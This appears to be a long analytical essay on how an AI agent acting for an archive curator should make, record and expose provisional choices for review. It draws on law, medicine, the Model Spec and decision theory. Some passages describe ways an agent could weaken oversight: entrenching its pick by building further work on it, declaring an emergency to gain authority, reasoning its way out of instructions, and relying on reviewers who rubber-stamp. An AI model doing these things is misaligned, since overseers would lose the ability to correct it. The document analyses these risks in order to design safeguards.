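The main criticism of the test is that the question often never comes up again. Groleau (2008), in *Interlocutory Injunctions*, quotes Lord Denning, a senior judge who wrote soon after the decision that "in 99 cases out of 100, the matter goes no further". In one of his cases, estate agents wanted to stop protesters from picketing their offices. A trial might have been two years away, and by then the campaign would have been over, so the interim order would in effect have decided the dispute. Groleau argues that judges should rule mainly on the merits in such cases, since there will be no trial. Lord Denning's figure is rhetorical, and Groleau admits having no data on how common these cases are. But Lord Diplock accepted the point in 1979, and held that where an order would in practice end the dispute, the judge should also consider how likely the claimant was to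 win.

This criticism applies fully to the recordings. Copying B settles which collection is saved that night, and the agent can't go on to consider the merits as a judge would, because it has already compared A and B under every permitted weighting. Calling the choice provisional doesn't help the recordings and only leaves the curator free to choose differently next time.

A court can ensure that a provisional choice gets a real review by ordering an early trial. In *Yodel Delivery Network Limited v Jacob Corlett & Ors* (2025), two companies claimed the right to a majority of the shares in Yodel, a parcel firm, and wanted to halt its reorganisation until a court had ruled. The first judge found a serious question to try but refused the order because money could compensate the two companies for the delay and their own promise to cover Yodel's losses was worthless. The judge also ordered an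 early trial of the share dispute, which the court listed for late October, less than five months later. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal and repeated the basic principle that a court should take the course likely to cause the "least irremediable prejudice".

In court, at least one side usually has a reason to bring the matter back, but the people who would miss the oral recordings may not know that anyone made a choice. The archive's record therefore needs to name a reviewer and a time for the review.

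### What a system learns from the log

A fallback choice can also do harm if a developer later uses the agent's log as training data. Suppose the log records only that the agent copied B when A was available. A system that treats every choice as a preference will infer that *w* is at most 0.5, which rules out half of the curator's permitted range even though the agent chose B at random.

Drawing lots many times doesn't solve this. If the agent faces the same choice ten times, the draws will split evenly only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the log will contain more of one option than the other. If it shows six Bs and four As, a system that always takes the option it believes the curator prefers will copy the survey records every time. If developers then train a new version on those choices, the six-to-four split will look like a firm rule. More data of the same kind can't correct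 the mistake because, as Wang points out, choices alone don't show whether someone had a preference or picked arbitrarily.

Developers should therefore leave the choice of B over A out of any data about the curator's preferences. They can keep the rest of the record, because the exclusion of N and the fact that both A and B passed the check are evidence of what the curator wants. The label also has to be a field in the log, because anyone who exports the choices will probably omit a separate note.

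A curator who writes "fine" at 08:00 may mean only that B was acceptable. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers might readily accept an AI's output at first but ultimately kept only 52% of its suggestions. Early acceptance therefore seems to be a poor guide to what people want. The review form should let the curator accept tonight's choice without changing the weights, and include a separate question about whether the range for *w* should change.

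### Whether anyone really reviews

All of this assumes that the curator will review the record carefully. Recent experiments on people who check AI agents' work are not very encouraging.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in another third, and had a defect that the check missed in the rest. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions, but they still left 43 of the 71 hidden defects unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

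Participants who found a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and the second figure comes from just six people. Participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but an archive could easily tell its curator how earlier provisional choices had turned out.

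In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better record, similar to the one above, helps people check an agent's work. They asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to imagine returning to an agent that had finished its work, and to judge whether its answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. One interface showed the agent's steps, and the other also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

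| | Steps only | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the difference in accuracy means little. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, although it too is based on a small sample. In an earlier study in the same series, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. A neat five-part record could reassure a curator in the same way, even if its entries were wrong.

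These experiments had correct answers, however, and the choice between A and B does not. The curator might overlook a mistake in the record, such as a wrong score, but B itself was permissible. A greater danger is that the curator will simply adopt the agent's pick, so *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen, is more relevant than missed errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured anchoring in computational pathology by comparing people's own estimates with those they gave after seeing an AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), the average was 0.51, and the effect was stronger under time pressure.

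If something similar happened at the archive, a curator who would have set *w* at 0.6, and so favoured the recordings, might take the choice of B as a sign that *w* is about 0.4. Moving halfway towards that figure would put the curator at 0.5, where the two collections score the same. The agent could reduce this risk by describing both collections and asking which the curator would save before revealing which one it copied. Dissanayake and colleagues mention research on similar methods, which make people think about a problem before they see an AI's advice.

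The choice of reviewer also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected tables of emissions data that an AI had labelled. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors in place. The quality of the AI's work on the first three screens did not affect how people reviewed the next seven, so an agent's early mistakes may not make its reviewers more careful.

The agent should flag choices selectively because even a careful reviewer has limited time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight of agents as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. If an agent flagged 40 choices a night and each took the 10.8 minutes that successful participants spent in the programming study, the curator would need more than seven hours to review them, though programming tasks are a rough guide at best.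 The agent could ask for individual review only when another option might have scored much better under some permitted weighting. Option A, for example, might have scored up to 2.8 points better. The curator could then sample the rest.

Choosing carefully what to flag can save reviewers a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

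Much less is known about whether people return to a decision weeks or months later. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves what happens to AI-written code after developers accept it to future research. Until there is better evidence, an archive would be wise to record how many provisional choices the curator opened, how long each review took and how often the curator changed something. If the curator approves every choice within seconds, the agent is in effect making the final decisions.

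### Work that builds on the choice

A review can also come too late because other work already depends on the choice. The judge who first granted the injunction against Ethicon gave weight to this danger. If doctors and patients had become used to Ethicon's stitch before the trial, American Cyanamid might have won and still been unable to take the product away without damaging its standing with its own customers.

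Suppose the failing drive unexpectedly survives the night, so that the curator could still replace B with A. The agent finished copying the survey records at 02:34 and has been indexing them since. Each hour of indexing would take 0.2 points' worth of effort to undo. A curator who settles on *w* = 0.6 would gain 1.4 points by switching to the recordings, so seven hours of indexing would cancel the gain. The curator would still have a reason to switch at 08:00, but not at 10:00. An agent could therefore entrench its own choice just by continuing to work on it.

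Dependent work can even undermine the review itself. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes how this might happen when several agents prepare code for human review. The first agent links the code to the wrong problem report, and the programmer approves the link without checking it. That error leads the next agent to write a misleading summary and another to pick reviewers with the wrong expertise.

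As a precaution, the agent can tag everything that relies on a provisional choice so that the curator can find it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls it "contamination" when an agent keeps and reuses a faulty state, and proposes tracking whether the state persists, whether later steps use it and whether anyone retracts it. Copying B was not a fault, but the same tracking would show the curator how much would have to change if they reversed that choice. The agent can also start with work that would be useful either way, such as testing the backup disk, and postpone anything it couldn't undo, such as announcing to other institutions that the archive now specialises in survey data.

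An expiry date stops a provisional choice from lasting by default. The injunction against Ethicon was to run only until the trial or a further order. At the archive, if the choice expires while the curator is ill, the agent must not delete the copy of B, since the archive would then have neither collection. It should instead start no new work that depends on the choice and pass the question to the deputy.

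Stopping all dependent work until the review would be too strict if the curator were away for two weeks and researchers needed the survey records. Capping the effort needed to undo that work is more flexible. With a cap of 1 point, the agent could do five hours of indexing, and a curator who settled on *w* = 0.6 would still gain 0.4 points by switching to A. The indexing would remove the reason to switch only if the curator's *w* lay between 0.5 and about 0.57, where A leads B by less than a point.

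## Guidance given in advance

Before the drive failed, the principal could have answered some of the questions that the agent leaves for review. *Standing guidance* is the instructions, priorities or limits that the principal gave before the choice arose. If the curator wrote in April that the oral recordings come first, the agent doesn't need to reach anyone at 02:00.

### Four forms of guidance

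A *ranking*, such as "if you can copy only one collection, copy the recordings", settles a conflict that the principal foresaw. It selects A from the options that the curator's aims leave open. The agent should exclude dominated options before it applies the ranking. Suppose the curator wrote only "cultural worth first", and the agent finds a way to copy the recordings that scores 10.1 for cultural worth but, without the catalogue, 0 for research use. Read literally, the ranking puts this copy above A, which scores (10, 2). But the copy beats A only if *w* is above 0.95, far outside the curator's range, so the agent should have excluded it already.

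A *limit* removes options but doesn't always settle the choice among the rest. If the curator has capped the disk space the agent may use and the full recordings don't fit, this rules out A and leaves the survey records (B) and the poor copies of both collections (D). B ranks higher when *w* is below two thirds, and D ranks higher above that. D never came first while A was available, but now it does under some permitted weightings.

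A *statement of purpose* says what the work is for. "We keep the voices that written history leaves out" is a reason to give cultural worth more weight, and the agent might take it to exclude every *w* below 0.45. That wouldn't settle the choice, because the survey records still lead by 6.3 to 5.6 at 0.45. The agent could settle it by raising the lower end to 0.51, but the curator's sentence doesn't contain that number, so an agent that read it so precisely would be making the decision itself.

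The principal can also name a *deputy* to make the decision when the conflict arises. A deputy can handle a conflict that nobody foresaw but, unlike a written ranking, may be unreachable. The curator should say whether the deputy is to decide as the curator would or to use their own judgement. If the curator has no preference between the options, the deputy can only use their own judgement.

### Following an instruction and predicting one

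An agent with no guidance might try to predict what the curator would have said. If the curator had a hidden ranking, more data about past choices should bring the prediction closer to certainty. But if those choices varied because neither collection was better, there is no preference to find, and even a perfect model could predict only how often the curator saves recordings, say 60% of the time.

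Even if the agent correctly predicts what the curator would have said, the curator has not made the decision. Chang makes a similar point about predicting commitments.

The curator was probably as torn in April as they would have been in the night. So "recordings first" can be a decision, made early by the person entitled to make it, rather than a preference they found by looking inward. This is why an instruction has an authority that even an accurate prediction lacks.

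OpenAI has added a similar principle to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should help people reflect and should not treat its forecast of their eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

Agents can't avoid prediction altogether. If the curator wrote "save the oral collection", the agent has to work out whether that includes the photographs filed with the tapes. That question has an answer, because the curator meant something by the phrase.

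### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is one of the most detailed examples of standing guidance for AI. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody, in any conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | OpenAI |
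| Developer | The business that built the application, or a default in the Spec | Higher levels; developers can also change the defaults |
| User | The person using it, or a default in the Spec | Higher levels; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Anyone above, even by implication |

A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if they contradict each other. When two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

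According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added rules for agents in September 2025. An agent and its user must share a *scope of autonomy*, which sets out the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, how to trade those off, and when it must stop and ask. The October 2025 version suggests recording the scope in fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost. Every scope needs a shutdown timer. When it expires, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may not act outside the scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

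Within its scope, an agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially ones it can reverse without the user's help. If it is still unsure how the user would trade off cost, speed, quality and side effects, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable "across plausible scenarios" and avoid significant risks that nobody approved.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. That revision organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz, who compared the new text with an earlier one, reports that the levels of authority are fundamentally unchanged.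 However, OpenAI moved the guidance on side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models don't yet fully do so.

### The Spec at the archive

Suppose the archive's agent runs on an OpenAI model, with the firm that sold the software as the developer and the curator as the user. The levels of authority can decide the case if the two disagree. If the firm told the agent to "finish any running job before starting another" and the agent has begun copying the recordings, it should continue, even if the curator wrote "survey records first". However, OpenAI also tells models to follow the intent of an instruction, so the agent might reasonably conclude that the firm never meant its rule to cover a dying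 drive.

The levels don't help with the original problem, though, because cultural worth and research use are both the curator's aims and so have equal authority. It would also be a mistake to favor the aim mentioned later. If the curator praised the recordings on Monday and the survey records on Friday, they care about both and haven't changed their mind.

The default to inaction suits the conflicts OpenAI had in mind better than the one at the archive. Root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, and an agent can usually comply with two prohibitions by doing nothing. The curator's aims both require action, so doing nothing (N) fails both. The default also doesn't apply as worded, because the curator's aims are not root-level principles.

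Under the 2025 text, a cautious model could still have seen a root-level conflict and stopped. The duty to follow instructions and the duty to minimise irreversible side effects were both at the root level, and the model might have counted the loss of the survey records as a side effect of copying the recordings. This reading is strained, because the drive causes the loss, not the copying. Moving the duty about side effects to the user level should remove the apparent conflict.

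The shutdown timer could do more damage. Suppose the curator sets it to 02:30, which seems generous for a nightly job. The agent finds the fault at 02:00, waits for a reply until the cut-off at 02:10 and then starts a 30-minute copy. The timer stops it at 02:30 with two thirds of the work done. If a partial copy is useless, the result is the same as N. The agent can't extend the timer, and the person who could is asleep. The agent should include the timer when calculating how long it can wait. In this case the cut-off for a reply is 02:00, so it should begin copying at once.

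The scope also takes priority over the preference for reversible steps. Paying the recovery firm to keep the drive running (W) would let the curator choose in the morning, but a maximum cost of zero rules it out. The agent can take this option only if the curator has approved the expense beforehand.

OpenAI's advice about acceptable assumptions comes closest to the agent's problem, and its effect depends on what counts as acceptable. One could treat each permitted weighting as a plausible scenario and call an option acceptable if it scores at least some minimum under every weighting. A's lowest score is 4.4, B's is 4.8 and D always scores 5, so which of them are acceptable depends on the minimum chosen.

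| Minimum acceptable score | Options acceptable at every permitted weight |
|---|---|
| 4.4 or less | A, B and D |
| Above 4.4, up to 4.8 | B and D |
| Above 4.8, up to 5 | D |
| Above 5 | None |

If the curator sets no minimum, the agent's choice of threshold can determine which option it picks. With a demanding but achievable threshold, it makes poor copies of both collections, an option that no permitted weighting ranks first. That might be acceptable from an assistant booking hotels, where a mediocre room is better than a disastrous one. It is less obviously right for an archive, where two poor copies may be of little use.

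OpenAI seems to know that the general text can't settle such questions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* argues that models often work where no single answer is morally correct, and that "intelligence alone" does not determine which trade-offs to make. The document's most useful contribution for the archive is probably the scope, because OpenAI wants the scope to resolve the most important uncertainties about the user's goals before work starts. The curator could do that with one line in the free-text field.

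### What the law allows an agent to do alone

Courts have long had to decide what a human agent may do when the owner of some goods is out of reach. English law calls the resulting authority *agency of necessity*. It developed largely from cases about ships' masters, who might be weeks away from a cargo's owner, and it has four main conditions:

1. The agent could not get the principal's instructions in time.
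2. The action was necessary to protect the principal's interests.
3. The agent acted honestly for the principal's benefit and not its own.
4. The action was reasonable and prudent in the circumstances.

In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company had agreed to carry tomatoes from Jersey to Covent Garden market in London. Bad weather delayed the ship, and a strike then held up the unloading at Weymouth. By then some of the tomatoes had gone bad. The company doubted that the rest would still be saleable when they reached London, so it sold them locally without contacting the owner.

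The Court of Appeal held the company liable for selling the tomatoes, because it could have asked the owner for instructions once the ship reached Weymouth and the trouble became clear. The owner might have sent a lorry, found a better buyer or preferred to take the risk. The tomatoes were perishable and selling them may have been sensible, but that was no defence because the company had failed the first condition.

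An archive agent that copied the recordings without ringing the curator would make the same mistake, even if the curator later agreed that A was a fine choice. The case also shows that the duty to ask begins when the agent learns of the problem. By the time the tomatoes were nearly worthless, the company had no time left to get an answer.

*Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924) depended on whether a sale was necessary. London fur merchants were holding skins for a customer in Bucharest, lost contact when Germany occupied Romania during the First World War, and sold the skins. The judge, McCardie, accepted that communication was impossible but found no need to sell, because the merchants could have put the furs in cold storage until the war ended. He also found that they had not acted honestly in the customer's interest. Prices were rising, so they had their own motive to sell. Cold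 storage was the merchants' equivalent of W. If the archive had already approved the recovery firm, an agent relying on this precedent would struggle to justify giving up either collection.

A principal may also receive the question and not reply. In *China Pacific v Food Corporation of India* (1981), salvors took wheat off a stranded ship and stored it in Manila. The owner knew this and gave no instructions. The House of Lords made the owner pay for the storage, mainly because the salvors had a duty to look after goods in their care. Lord Simon also discussed agency of necessity, and treated an owner who is told of the situation but gives no instructions much like one who can't be reached. A curator who reads the agent's message at 02:05 and doesn't reply is in a similar position.

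American law reaches a similar result through the authority the agent was originally given. The Restatements are influential summaries of US law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an agent has emergency authority if something unforeseen happens, its instructions don't cover it, and it is not practicable to contact the principal. The agent may then do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in its charge. The *Restatement (Third)* (2006) puts more emphasis on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's instructions and objectives when it decides how to act.

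Under the American conditions, emergency authority only fills gaps in the agent's instructions. If the curator foresaw a failing drive and wrote "never pay for outside recovery", the agent can't use the emergency to justify paying. These doctrines also don't rank A and B. They permit the agent to act for the archive, and a court would presumably find either choice reasonable.

The law is more permissive than OpenAI, which prohibits out-of-scope actions even when they would benefit the user. There is a case for being stricter with AI agents. A court can review a railway company's decision and order it to pay, which gives the company a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no money to lose, and thousands of copies might make the same misjudgement in one night. If an agent could gain authority by declaring an emergency, it would also have a reason to declare one.

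But strictness can leave the archive with nothing if the scope omits something the agent needs. The curator could instead write a narrow emergency power into the scope, allowing the agent to spend up to a stated sum on recovery if a drive is failing and neither the curator nor the deputy answers by the cut-off. The agent then has the authority that a court might have given a human, and doesn't have to infer it.

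### Patients who can no longer decide

Medicine has tested both written guidance and deputies on a large scale. An *advance directive* records what someone wants if they become too ill to decide. It may be a living will, which accepts or refuses certain treatments, or appoint a relative or friend as a *surrogate*. Doctors usually ask the surrogate to decide as the patient would have. If nobody knows what that would be, the surrogate considers the patient's interests.

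Surrogates are only moderately good at predicting patients' wishes. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that asked patients what they would want in hypothetical medical situations and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 responses, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when patients had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand.

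Written directives don't seem to help surrogates much in predicting what patients want. Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication*, ran a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates saw the patient's directive, some also discussed it with the patient, and a control group predicted without it. None of the interventions significantly improved accuracy.

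Some surrogates surely know their relatives badly, but errors can also arise because the patient has no settled view. Such a patient may still tick a box on a questionnaire, and the surrogate then has to guess which one. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of patients' answers reflect firm wishes and 40% are arbitrary picks between two boxes. A surrogate who correctly predicts 80% of the firm wishes and half of the arbitrary picks will be right 68% of the time (0.48 + 0.20). Perfect knowledge of the patient's wishes would raise this only to 80%. These studies can't show how much of the real error has this cause, because they record a choice for every question whether or not the patient had a preference.

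*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Choices as Well as Patients' Chosen Surrogates Do* (Smucker et al., 2000) gives another reason for caution. It reports that assuming a patient wants what most patients want was about as accurate as asking the surrogate. Yet few people would want a hospital to rely on average preferences instead of asking their spouse. People appoint a surrogate partly to settle who has the right to choose, which accuracy doesn't measure.

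The same distinction applies to the archive. A survey might show that 70% of curators would save oral recordings first. An agent could use that figure to predict this curator's choice, but this curator took no part in the other curators' decisions and has not delegated anything to them.

Patients also disagree about how binding their own guidance should be. *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (Sehgal et al., 1992) surveyed 150 dialysis patients on how much freedom doctors and surrogates should have to override a directive if that seemed best. About 39% would allow none, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete freedom. A doctor who treated every directive as strict, or every directive as advice, would be wrong about many of these patients. A curator can avoid this problem by marking each line of guidance as an order or a suggestion.

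### Cases nobody foresaw

The most common objection to standing guidance is that no one can write down every case in advance. Economists study this problem in *incomplete contracts*, agreements that don't specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this work to machines. Contracts have gaps because people can't imagine every situation, writing terms takes effort, and courts couldn't check compliance with some terms. Designers who specify an AI system's goals face similar difficulties.

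Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human employee would walk round the vase without being told, because employment contracts come with a large body of shared norms and implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some way to draw on such norms too.

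Norms would help the archive's agent avoid N, since any archivist would condemn letting both collections go. They probably wouldn't help it choose between A and B, because respectable archivists could defend either. Economists such as Grossman and Hart (1986) deal with such gaps by looking at who has the right to decide what a contract leaves open. At the archive that right belongs to the curator and then to the deputy, so the gap remains if neither answers.

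A ranking can also fail when the agent knows every relevant rule. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) simulated an uncrewed ship with standing orders to protect merchant vessels from pirates. Pirates attack four vessels at once, and the ship can reach only one in time. Ranking its duties doesn't help, because protecting each vessel is the same duty. The ship did best when it combined each vessel's ransom value with the chance of reaching that vessel in time. That worked because the agent could measure every outcome in money. The archive has no such common measure, so A and B might remain incomparable even with more information about the collections.

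Guidance doesn't have to foresee events as long as it covers the conflicts they produce. The curator doesn't need to know whether a failing drive, a flood or a fire will threaten the collections. An archive with 20 collections has 190 possible pairs, but a priority list of 20 lines ranks every pair. The list doesn't show whether to save the first collection or the second and third together, so the curator might add a line about that.

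Simulations can reveal such gaps before they matter. In another of Jones and colleagues' scenarios, the ship has urgent orders to return to base when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. They ran 1,000 simulations with different weights on rescue and return. A weighting that looked sensible overall sometimes made the ship turn back after spotting the sailor, which violates a widely held norm that rescue becomes a duty once someone is in sight. A policy of never abandoning a sailor once spotted performed almost as well and avoided those cases. The guidance needed a fixed limit rather than adjusted weights. A curator could likewise test a draft list on a dozen invented failures and look for choices that seem plainly wrong.

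### Guidance that conflicts or goes out of date

Guidance may also contain the conflict it was supposed to settle. A mission statement that promises to "preserve our heritage and support research" only repeats the archive's two aims. Jones and colleagues list incommensurability as a separate type of conflict, which arises when constraints appeal to values with no common unit. Longer guidance can have the same defect. Mowshowitz observes that the five values in the new Model Spec frequently conflict, and complains that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

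It is best for guidance to cover the conflict between values as well as the values themselves. A curator might write, "We care about both, but if you can save only one, save the recordings," which is useful even without a reason. A curator who can't bear to write this could delegate the decision to a deputy or tell the agent which fallback rule to use. If the curator does none of these, the agent learns only that the curator hasn't decided.

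Some guidance was right when the principal wrote it but no longer is. Patients' wishes about end-of-life care are an imperfect but useful comparison. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed research on whether these wishes change. In 17 of the 24 studies with suitable data, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Most wishes therefore last, but a living will that is several years old may well contain something its writer would now change.

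Guidance for AI changes faster than that. OpenAI's release notes list updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and another followed that October. Under the October 2025 text, a model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones. This protects it from forged updates, but a model in service can be following superseded instructions.

Giving a reason with each instruction makes it easier to tell when the instruction is out of date. For example, "Recordings first, because no other copy exists" no longer applies if a university turns out to hold a duplicate set. A clever agent might argue its way out of any instruction that comes with a reason. The curator can reduce this risk by letting the agent set the ranking aside only if the stated fact has changed and someone else's records confirm it. The agent could then rely on a catalogue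 entry showing the duplicates, but not on its own opinion that the recordings had become less important.

An expiry date prompts the curator to review the guidance, but the agent needs to know what to do if the date passes without a review. An expired ranking is still a reasonable way to choose between A and B. Both are undominated, so the curator's aims exclude neither, and the ranking is at least a decision the curator once made. The agent should follow it and record that it had expired. But the agent should treat expired permission to spend money or delete files as withdrawn, because otherwise it would gain authority from the curator's failure to renew the permission. For the same reason, an expired limit should stay in force until the curator removes it.

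## Secondary tests, picking at random and letting the AI decide

Suppose the curator left no ranking, nobody is answering, and the archive can't keep the drive working until morning. The agent has ruled out doing nothing (N), which leaves the oral recordings (A), the survey records (B) and the poor copies of both collections (D). It hasn't started on any of them, so the status quo rule doesn't help. It can apply a further test or draw lots. A more ambitious proposal is to let an AI revise its own aims until one option ranks above the others.

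### Levi's two-stage rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people can act without settling the conflicts among their values, either beforehand or by acting. Most theories of rational choice assume that they do one or the other. *Conflict and Social Agency* (Levi 1982) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Levi argues that the student could join the Free French without concluding that this was best, all things considered, and could still regard the conflict as unresolved. He meant his account to apply to institutions and automata as well as people.

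Under Levi's rule, the agent keeps only the options that rank highest under at least one permitted weighting. If several remain, it applies a secondary test to those alone. One such test is *security*, which selects the option with the least bad worst case.

| Option | Where it comes first | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| A: copy the oral recordings | *w* above 0.5 | 4.4, at *w* = 0.3 |
| B: copy the survey records | *w* below 0.5 | 4.8, at *w* = 0.7 |
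| D: make poor copies of both | Nowhere | 5, at every *w* |

D is undominated but never comes first, because the better of A and B always scores at least 6. Levi's rule therefore drops D, and the agent copies the survey records because their worst score is higher than the recordings'. If the agent applied the worst-case test to all three options before dropping any, it would choose D, and the archive would get two poor copies instead of one good one.

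This worst-case test is simpler than Levi's own, which is based on the outcomes an option might lead to. He illustrates his test with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds one red ball, 89 white and ten blue. Many prudent people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble that pays nothing on red, $1 million on white and $5 million on blue. But the same people often choose $5 million on blue alone over $1 million on red or blue. Under standard theory, these choices are inconsistent, because the two options in each pair pay the same on white.

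Levi's explanation is that these people may not have decided whether the first million is worth more or less than ten times as much as the next four. Until they do, either option in each pair could be better, so they turn to security. In the first pair, the certain million has the better worst case. In the second pair, the worst case is nothing either way, so they compare the next-worst payoffs, which are $5 million and $1 million.

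At the archive, the agent knows what each copy would contain, so 4.4 is only A's score when research use counts for most. Comparing it with B's 4.8 assumes that a point at *w* = 0.3 is worth the same as a point at *w* = 0.7. Levi treats the zero and the unit of such scales as free choices. If the agent rescales each weighting so that the worst of the three options scores 0 and the best scores 1, A and B both have a worst score of 0 and tie on the test. The result also depends on where the curator's range ends. With a lower limit of 0.36 instead of 0.3, A's worst score would be 4.88 and the agent would copy the recordings.

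A test closer to Levi's would compare the outcomes if the drive dies early. If half of the survey records would still be useful but half of the recordings would be an unreadable file, B has the better worst outcome under every permitted weighting, whatever the scale, which is a much better reason to copy B than a lead of 0.4 points.

### Whether to exclude the compromise

In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), Levi defends dropping options like D. Two allied leaders, George and Tony, must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George wants to stay the course and Tony wants to leave at once. Both rank a phased withdrawal second. If each rates it less than halfway from his worst option to his best, no weighted average of their ratings can put it first. Levi calls such an option "second worst" and says they must not choose it. If both rate it at least halfway up, they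 may choose it.

On the same scale, D is 21% of the way up at *w* = 0.3 and 7% at *w* = 0.7. The best option depends on the weighting, but it is not D under any permitted weighting. An agent that chose D to avoid taking sides would therefore be acting on a view that no reasonable weighting supports.

Levi's rule does allow good compromises. If faster equipment raised D's score to 6.1 at every weight, D would score highest for *w* between about 0.48 and 0.51. It would then pass the first stage and win the worst-case test easily.

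Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley set a lower standard, which lets an agent take any undominated option. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, objects that their standard leaves out how good the options are. Suppose someone with no view about the odds can bet for or against a claim, or decline to bet. If each bet wins $55 or loses $45, declining is never best, because either bet gains $5 on average at even odds, and one of them gains more at any other odds. If each bet wins $45 or loses $55, declining is best at even odds. Levi's first stage forbids declining in the first case and allows it in the second. Sen and Walley's standard allows it in both, even though the bets are clearly worse in the second.

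Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a principle more favorable to D. It permits an act if, however the world turns out, the result is no worse than that of any alternative. D is not worse than A or B, so the agent may choose it. But they would not require the agent to choose D on the basis of its worst score, since they call rules based only on the worst case "absurd in their extremism".

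The best argument for keeping D is that a weighted sum may understate how much losing a whole collection matters to the curator. If the curator multiplied the two scores instead of adding them (raising each to the power of its weight), D would come first for *w* between about 0.54 and 0.57. An agent should therefore follow Levi and drop D only if its designers have checked with the curator how the scores combine. If the curator would find two poor copies useless, as many archivists might, the case for dropping D is stronger than the scores indicate.

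### Whether a secondary test secretly ranks the options

An agent that always broke deadlocks by the worst-case test would copy B every time it faced these scores. It would behave as if it ranked B above A, a ranking that doesn't follow from the curator's aims.

The suspicion is stronger for tests that have nothing to do with the original aims. Suppose the agent copies whichever collection needs less disk space. If the curator cares about disk space, it should have been one of the aims. If not, it is hard to see why disk space should decide which collection survives. The small-improvement test makes this look even stranger, because a few spare gigabytes would settle the choice between A and B when slightly better sound on the recordings doesn't.

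Levi replies that one can choose an option without preferring it. The agent consults the secondary test only when its aims don't settle the choice, and never weighs the test against them. The agent's choices support this reply. Suppose a fault makes A impossible, leaving B and D. D now comes first when *w* is above two thirds, so both options pass the first stage, and D then beats B on the secondary test by 5 to 4.8. The agent therefore chooses B when A is available and D when it isn't, which no fixed ranking of the three could produce.

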